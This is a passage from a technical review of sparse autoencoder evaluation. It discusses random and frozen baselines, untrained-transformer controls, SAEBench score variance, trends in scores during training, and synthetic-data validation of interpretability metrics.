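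The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The frozen atoms in the table come from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, which improves their reconstruction. More importantly, both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. Explanation and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, so a good encoder can score well whatever the atoms are. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for these tests. Its probing score of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues found for single coordinates of the residual stream, and only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7.

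The soft-frozen decoder can learn a lot within its limit. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can be 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. If the added direction is a true feature, the atom's cosine with the feature is 0.6, while a typical random direction in this 2,304-dimensional space has a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an atom starting close enough to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out exact matches but not useful partial ones.

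They also tried tighter limits, including 0.95, which lets an atom reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a new direction. The editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of the performance therefore remains when atoms have much less freedom, although a cosine of 0.31 is still far above chance.

Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The editing results from the second Gemma layer and from Llama are not very informative, because even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and copying no latents should score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

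### A fully random autoencoder

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit of SAEBench, includes a control that partly answers Korznikov and colleagues. Chanin took a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,000 latents and made two damaged copies. In one, he shuffled the atoms so that each latent had the wrong atom. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random values and set a threshold that gave nearly the same L0 as the original.

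| Metric | Original | Shuffled atoms | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Written explanations | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The sae-probes metric is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. SAEBench added it after publication.

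The fully random autoencoder scores lower on all six metrics, so the benchmarks can detect the absence of any learning. But shuffling the atoms has no effect on probing or explanations, which helps explain why the frozen decoder did so well at probing. A good score on these two tests is therefore no evidence that the atoms are right, which matters to anyone who wants to steer with them. Without the original for comparison, someone might also mistake 0.745, the score random weights achieve, for a weak but meaningful result.

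### Untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the autoencoder alone and randomised the language model. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each:

- the model as it was before training;
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
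- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place.

As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

They then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder with the fuzzing test, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models.

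These scores are less strange than they first appear. A random transformer still gives the word "bank" a fairly consistent vector, so a latent can detect "bank" and a description can say so accurately. Heap and colleagues show why a random layer need not destroy this structure. If the input is x = Dz for some sparse code z, multiplying it by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. This covers only the linear part of a network. In small experiments, a random two-layer network even seemed to make its outputs easier to encode sparsely, both for artificial data and for GloVe word vectors.

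The trained and random models did differ in how widely their latents' activation was spread across tokens. For each latent, the researchers measured this spread as the entropy −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, it rose in deeper layers, as expected if latents become more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly detected one or a few particular tokens. An ordinary explanation score does not reward abstraction, so it can miss this difference.

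Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the wider gap in small models. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more structure about chess from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that words are already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be.

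Heap and colleagues show that a high average explanation score is not evidence that autoencoders learn something extra from trained models, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra. Someone who reports such a score for a trained model can run the same procedure on an untrained copy and report both scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this control and randomising parts of the autoencoder test different sources of apparent interpretability, so neither can replace the other.

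### Repeating the benchmark

Chanin's audit also measured how much SAEBench scores vary between runs by running each metric five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents. The number after each latent-removal metric's name is how many latents the test switches off.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
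| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Written explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
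| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when a researcher runs the metric once on each of two autoencoders. If one run has standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation s√2. Because s comes from only five runs, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, which gives a threshold of 3.93s. Averaging three runs for each autoencoder lowers the threshold to about 2.3s by the same formula. (The audit gives 1.6s, which does not follow from it.)

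These thresholds cover only the noise in the metric. Retraining the same design also changes the score, so claims about designs need larger differences or several training runs.

### Scores during training

A measure of quality should generally improve as an autoencoder trains. To test whether benchmark scores do, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, probing, explanation and RAVEL scores rose. Targeted probe perturbation rose when the test removed up to 10 latents but fell for all four autoencoders when it removed 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even at its standard setting of 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

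The same two metrics also did badly on artificial data, where Chanin could check them against known features. A fall in their scores is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that further training spread a concept such as gender over more latents, which would make the concept harder to remove, or that the metrics are unreliable.

He then compared four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in the number of nested sizes drawn at each training step. He trained each version three times and split the variation in every score into differences between versions, differences between training runs, and changes during a run. Differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, a share that noise alone would exceed less than one time in 1,000. Four of the seven were basic statistics, such as explained variance and the share of live latents. The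 other three were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes.

For nine of the 34 scores, each training run produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would do this 38% of the time, so a single run of these metrics on similar autoencoders is almost no help in identifying the best one. The different metrics' rankings of these similar autoencoders also had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another, compared with 0.44 for the more varied set.

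### Scores against known answers

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three benchmark tasks. The probing task, for example, is to tell whether a certain feature is active. RAVEL and written explanations need real text, so he could not test them this way. The table gives rank correlations with MCC, for features frequent enough that the dictionary should contain them.

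| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores track MCC fairly well but don't distinguish good dictionaries reliably. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation between probing scores and F1 at that setting was −0.22, probably in part because a probe can compensate for latents that are active too often, whereas F1 penalises them.

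Neither of the two removal metrics is reliable at any setting. Targeted probe perturbation rises during training with 10 latents but is unrelated to MCC, while with 500 it is related to MCC but falls during training. Spurious correlation removal agrees with MCC at 10 latents, but there it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

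### Why sae-probes did best

The most reliable metric was sae-probes, mainly for two reasons. It averages over 113 datasets instead of the original version's five, so an odd result on one dataset matters less. If each dataset added independent noise of the same size, this would reduce the noise in the average by a factor of √(113/5), or about 4.8. sae-probes also chooses the strength of each probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation, whereas the original version uses fixed settings, so a poor setting is less likely to hide information that the latents contain.

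Even so, sae-probes separated versions of the same design poorly and gave the autoencoder with shuffled atoms the same score as the original. Checking whether the atoms are right requires a test that uses them, such as RAVEL.

### Consequences for published rankings

Some of the SAEBench findings reported earlier are better supported than others. The two removal metrics now add little evidence in favor of Matryoshka autoencoders. The conclusion that larger dictionaries make spurious correlations harder to remove is also doubtful, although results on the absorption metric, which Chanin did not audit, point in the same direction. Rankings by reconstruction are the most repeatable, but on artificial data an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while recovering the true features very poorly.

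Small gaps in explanation scores are hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues compared scores of 0.88 and 0.90, each from a single run with 200 latents. In Chanin's control experiment, which also used 200 latents, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise. The two autoencoders may be equally easy to explain, or full training may have a real advantage that the test was too small to detect.

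The audit's language-model experiments used only Gemma 2 2B, except for the repeated runs, which included autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder in the varied set was trained only once. The other set had three runs per version, the minimum for dividing up the variation.

### What artificial data may get wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is a minimum test, because a method that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real model, where some features may be circles or other shapes. Korznikov and colleagues similarly say that adding realistic correlations to their independent features would only make the task harder.

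But artificial data can also be harder than real data. Both sets of experiments use random or nearly random directions, whereas a trained network might arrange its features so that those that occur together interfere less. Real activations may also have fewer active features per dimension than the 20 per 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used. TopK's success on their artificial data did not carry over to Gemma activations, where TopK autoencoders with frozen parts were about as competitive with fully trained ones as those of the other designs were.

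Small changes to the data can also reverse a result. Xiao and Wilson generated activations from 16 known directions in eight dimensions and studied an output layer that stretches some directions up to 100 times more than others. Undoing the stretching before training raised recovery from 0.50 to 0.84 when they defined the features before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they defined them afterward. The stretching was the same in both cases, and nobody knows which case applies to a real model.

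Chanin found similar sensitivity when he changed SynthSAEBench itself. The correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often. Both figures are imprecise because each comes from only five trained autoencoders. Researchers can't tell which version is more realistic because they don't know how many features a language model has, how often the features occur together or how far they form hierarchies.
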